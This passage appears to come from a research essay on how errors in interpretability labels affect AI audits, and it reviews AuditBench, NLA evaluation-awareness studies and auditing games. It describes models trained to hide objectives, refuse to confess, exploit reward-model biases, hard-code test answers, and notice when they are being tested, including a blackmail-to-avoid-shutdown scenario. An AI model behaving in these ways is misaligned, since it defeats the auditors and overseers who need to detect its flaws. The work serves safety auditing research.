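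An auditor may also treat a unit's inactivity as evidence that a behavior is absent, which is risky when the label is too broad. Suppose a unit labeled "deception" fires only on fiction about liars. It stays inactive through 1,000 conversations with customers, and the auditor reports that the model did not deceive anyone. But the unit would have stayed inactive even if the model had deceived those customers. A label that is too narrow is safer for this purpose. If the unit were labeled "fiction about liars" but fired on all deception, its inactivity would rule out more than the auditor realized.

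Finally, an auditor may use an explanation to support a claim about motive, such as "the model refused because it suspected a test". The wrong grain is a serious error here, because an explanation that mentions tests may describe the topic of the conversation rather than the model's beliefs about its own situation. Missing causal evidence is just as serious, because the model might suspect a test but refuse for another reason.

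This ranking of errors rests on reasoning about how auditors use explanations. Existing studies test parts of it, but no experiment has established it.

### Giving the errors different weights

The F-beta score is a version of F1 that lets a researcher weight recall and precision differently:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

In terms of counts, this is (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP], so each false negative counts as much as β² false positives. With β = 1 the score is F1. Raising β gives recall more weight, and lowering it gives precision more weight. For the pet unit, "animal" has precision 0.1 and recall 1, while "dog" has precision 1 and recall 0.6.

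| Label | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| "dog" | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The order reverses at a β of about 3.7. An auditor searching for units that respond to hamsters might accept a β of 5, since the label "animal" at least gives them a reason to check the unit. An auditor who treats a unit's inactivity as evidence that a topic is absent needs a β below 1, because the pet unit stays inactive on nine out of ten sentences about animals. No value of β is suitable for a claim about motive, because the formula measures only how well the label predicts firing. A label that predicts firing perfectly scores 1 at every β, even if the unit has no influence on what the model does.

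An auditor who can directly estimate how bad each type of error is doesn't need to choose a β. "Dog" produces 400 false negatives and "animal" produces 9,000 false positives, so "animal" is the better label if a false negative is more than 22.5 times as bad as a false positive. "Animal" gets the higher F-beta score once β², the weight of a false negative relative to a false positive, exceeds 13.5. This threshold is lower because the F-beta score also increases with true positives, and "dog" has fewer of them.

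Averages over many units need weights too. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that an ordinary average of interpretability scores gives equal weight to features that fire constantly and features that hardly ever fire. Suppose 99 features each fire on one token in 1,000 and score 0.9, while one feature fires on one token in five and scores 0.1. The plain average is 0.89. Weighting each score by how often the feature fires gives 0.36, which better describes what a person would find by looking up the features active on a typical text. But the weighted average could mislead an auditor looking for a rare hazard, because a feature that fires once in a million tokens barely affects it.

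### Searching for hidden behavior

Researchers have used labels as a search aid since they first looked for safety-relevant features in a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues had too many features to inspect them all, so they mainly ran prompts about a concept and examined the features that fired most strongly. Automated labels then helped them quickly see what each feature might represent. This procedure partly protects against narrow labels, because it selects features by how strongly they fire rather than by the words in their labels. The auditor must still think of a suitable prompt, and may pass over a feature whose label looks irrelevant.

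An auditing game tests whether such searches work. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and others try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so later studies have used language-model agents as auditors.

*AuditBench* has 56 target models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests. Each behavior appears in four models, which differ in how the researchers instilled it and in how they trained the model not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target and in most conditions also has one extra tool. It submits ten guesses,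 and the audit succeeds if any of them matches the hidden behavior. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Auditor's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and samples of what a user might say, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced openings for replies, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
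| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on one easy group of targets, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. These tools raised the average success rate in that group from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but lowered it by about 4 points on targets with stronger training against confession. SAE features gave little benefit on average in any group.

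Labeled SAE features did help in individual cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with labeled SAE features and 14 with activation oracles. Feature labels about AI governance and criticism of government led the auditor to ask about AI policy.

The SAE tool also shows where a bad label could do harm. It collects the 50 most active features at each token of 50 fixed prompts, along with labels published by the company Goodfire. A language model then discards features whose labels sound low-level or syntactic, and tokens whose features share no theme. The feature described earlier fires on function words but promotes "she" and "her". Its label would describe the triggers accurately, but the filter would probably discard the feature before the auditor saw it. Sheshadri and colleagues do not report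 how many useful features the filter removed.

### Good evidence that does not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and guessed the behavior. In another, a judge who already knew the behavior decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for this gap.

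In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it, though it was a useful tool. Agents also failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. For this model, the SAE tool produced a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The label identified the right subject but not what the model did with it, and the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

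The third reason is false leads, which weaken the argument that broad labels do little harm in a search. Steering toward honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents spent time investigating these faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. False alarms about some hazards can therefore make an auditor with limited time miss a real one.

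Descriptions of activations can cause the same problem. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent read descriptions of how fine-tuning had changed a model. Stock phrases kept recurring, and the agent mistook them for the main finding, so its conclusions rarely mentioned the harmful behavior. The descriptions still led to much better results than examining the model's behavior alone.

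*AuditBench* does not penalize an agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, and every target has a hidden behavior to find. Its success rate therefore resembles recall. It measures how well a tool supports a search, but not how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model or clear a dangerous one.

### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much reassurance silence can give. Let p be the probability of the hazard before the auditor looks, s the share of hazardous texts on which the unit fires, and f the share of harmless texts on which it fires:

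P(hazard | silence) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 10 percent and f is 1 percent. If the unit fires on 95 percent of hazardous texts, the probability of the hazard drops to about 0.6 percent when the unit doesn't fire. If it fires on only 5 percent of them, the probability drops only to 9.6 percent, so the auditor has learned almost nothing.

Here s is the label's precision on the kind of text under audit, which may be very different from its precision on ordinary text. For example, if a unit fires only on fictional liars, the label "deception" could have high precision in a collection made up mostly of novels, but its precision would be close to zero in a collection of customer conversations.

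A single feature can miss much of a hazard, as results from Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind show. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. To make the test hard, they disguised some harmful requests and included harmless ones that looked harmful, such as requests that asked only how many words a dangerous request contains. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, which can use the whole activation, and tested both on kinds of requests absent from training.

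The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new kinds of request. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found that adding SAE features to ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve them.

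Smith and colleagues selected features by how well they separated the requests, not by their labels, so bad labels cannot explain the result. An auditor who relied on one feature labeled "harmful requests" would be unlikely to do better, even with the most accurate label possible. The researchers list several possible causes, including that harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model and that the autoencoder may have failed to learn the concept cleanly. AUC combines missed requests with false alarms, so the result doesn't show how often an auditor would be wrong to treat an inactive feature as a sign that a request is harmless.

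The comparison also favors the probe in one respect, because a probe needs examples of a hazard that someone has already thought of, while SAE features can reveal things nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmless requests from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training the probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut. A rough label for the feature was enough, since the researchers could check the texts themselves.

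If a description of an activation doesn't mention something, that is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined twelve models with a secret word, like those used to test activation oracles. The descriptions mentioned the word at only 14 to 27 percent of text positions. An auditor who read one description that didn't mention the word would usually be wrong to conclude that the model had no secret word.

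Reading more positions helps, but the best positions to read depend on the hazard. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions named secret words far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere. They also gave a model clerical tasks it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented an answer without saying so. Signs of the invention were about equally common throughout the invented answer. Averaging activations over neighboring tokens therefore made inventions easier to detect, up to the length of that answer, but made secret words harder to detect.

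### Does the model think it is being tested?

Claims about motive often concern evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognizes tests could behave worse in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 had not mentioned. One scenario tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model declined without saying that it suspected a test, but a description of its activations called the scenario "constructed".

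To measure this, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A language model judged whether each description showed awareness of being tested, and one positive judgment was enough to count the whole transcript as aware. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.

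The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. This is an error of grain, because the descriptions were accurate about the topic but did not show that the model thought it was being evaluated. An auditor who saw only the count would have reported evaluation awareness in 4 percent of ordinary conversations.

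Such errors are more likely because one token is enough to flag a transcript. If errors were independent, a false judgment at one token in about 1,200 would flag 4 percent of transcripts. The researchers treat 4 percent as a rough noise level, but that figure comes from two cases out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 percent. An evaluation that scores slightly above 5 percent may therefore not differ from ordinary use.

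Three comparisons support the measure. It was higher on evaluations than on ordinary use. It rose when the researchers steered the model toward awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote test questions to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, although some differences were small enough to be noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing conditions, but that a score of 20 percent does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time.

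These comparisons don't fully solve the problem of grain. The judge accepted descriptions that named a benchmark's format, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model might recognize a familiar type of question without concluding that anyone is testing it. Rewriting a question to look less like an exam would make both the recognition and the conclusion less likely, so the fall in the measure doesn't show which of the two the descriptions had picked up.

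The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than the model stated openly in its own text. One reason is that it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But even descriptions of tokens right beside the open statements did not mention awareness. A low score therefore does not prove that a model had no suspicions.

### From a description to a motive

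Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an auditing game based on one by Marks and colleagues. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. To win, an auditing agent had to discover the odd behaviors and show that the model had learned that they exploited known biases.

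Agents with an NLA could do this without searching the training data. In a typical success, the agent prompted the model to produce an odd recipe and found the behavior described as a known reward-model bias. SAE features did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The feature labels could be accurate and still be at the wrong grain for a claim about motive. Better labels would probably not have helped, because the autoencoder seems to have had no clear feature for the connecting idea. In an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained without them.

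Despite its success, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found, and NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models at all. The NLA also started as a copy of the target, so it already contained some information about the invented study. This is legitimate in an audit, because a company can copy its own model, but it makes the game easier than one in which no document describes the motive.

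Another case shows that a claim about motive can depend on timing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. The researchers concluded that it had worked out 491 in advance and merely registered the discrepancy, rather than planning to mislead the user, because the descriptions referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, not before. A separate method that traces causes through SAE features also found that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the calculator's.

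Bazzani and Mossing directly tested whether descriptions can identify the reason for a mistake. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If the model chose the marked answer but answered correctly without the mark, the mark had caused the mistake. If it gave the same wrong answer both times, the mistake had another cause. A judge then used NLA descriptions to try to tell the two cases apart, with 438 examples of each.

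Longer training and better NLA designs improved many of the study's other results, but neither improved this one after the first 100 training steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest, as one explanation, that activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. That would also fit CHIVE's finding that such tools did not help readers predict the effects of edited prompts. Denamganaï similarly argues that claims about a model's plans and intentions are the hardest to check, because a reader can tell from the conversation whether a description has the topic right, but not what the model intended.

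An auditor has to intervene on the model to support a causal claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists three checks for features. Necessity means switching the feature off removes the behavior, sufficiency means switching it on alone produces the behavior, and specificity means its effects match the concept in its label and no other. Suppose an auditor says that a model refused a request because it suspected a test. Switching off the relevant feature should make the refusal less likely, and switching it on in an ordinary conversation should make a similar refusal more likely. If switching it on also makes the model refuse harmless requests about cooking, the label "suspects a test" is probably too narrow for the feature's effects. A failed necessity check is weaker evidence against the claim, for the same reason as with single neurons.

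### No study isolates the explanation's error

None of these studies introduces controlled errors into the explanations of a fixed set of units and measures how often audits succeed. *AuditBench* compares tools that differ in many respects at once, and its SAE tool uses only one set of labels. The auditing game with NLAs compares two methods, not better and worse explanations from the same method. The DeepMind study tests features without depending on their labels.

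Bazzani and Mossing come closest to showing which errors matter most in an audit. Their extra training for true claims removed many false details without making results on the audit tasks meaningfully worse. Those details may have mattered little because several of the tasks require only a general impression, such as an author's native language or age group. But the training also made the descriptions less sensitive to added concepts, so it changed more than the number of false claims.

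A study of steering, a different practical task, suggests that explanation scores may be poor guides to usefulness. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared the interpretability scores of whole autoencoders with how much steering improved when researchers selected the best features. The rank correlation was about −0.07, close to zero. However, a score that doesn't predict success at steering might still predict success at searching labels.

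Results from implanted behaviors may not carry over to behaviors that arise on their own. Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers usually implant behaviors through narrow training, and the details of this training can greatly change how well a tool works. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2 percent for the hardest group of models to 51.3 percent for the easiest. This difference was much larger than the effect of most tools.

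To test the argument about the three uses directly, researchers could give auditors the same units with four sets of labels: accurate, too narrow, too broad and at the wrong grain. Some target models would have a hidden behavior and others would have none. The researchers would count hazards found, harmless models accused and dangerous models cleared, and would check the auditors' claims about motive by intervening on the models. If the argument is right, narrow labels should reduce the number of hazards found, and broad ones should increase the number of dangerous models cleared. The case for favoring recall in a search would fail if broad labels reduced the number of hazards found as much as narrow ones did, because auditors ran out of time following false leads.
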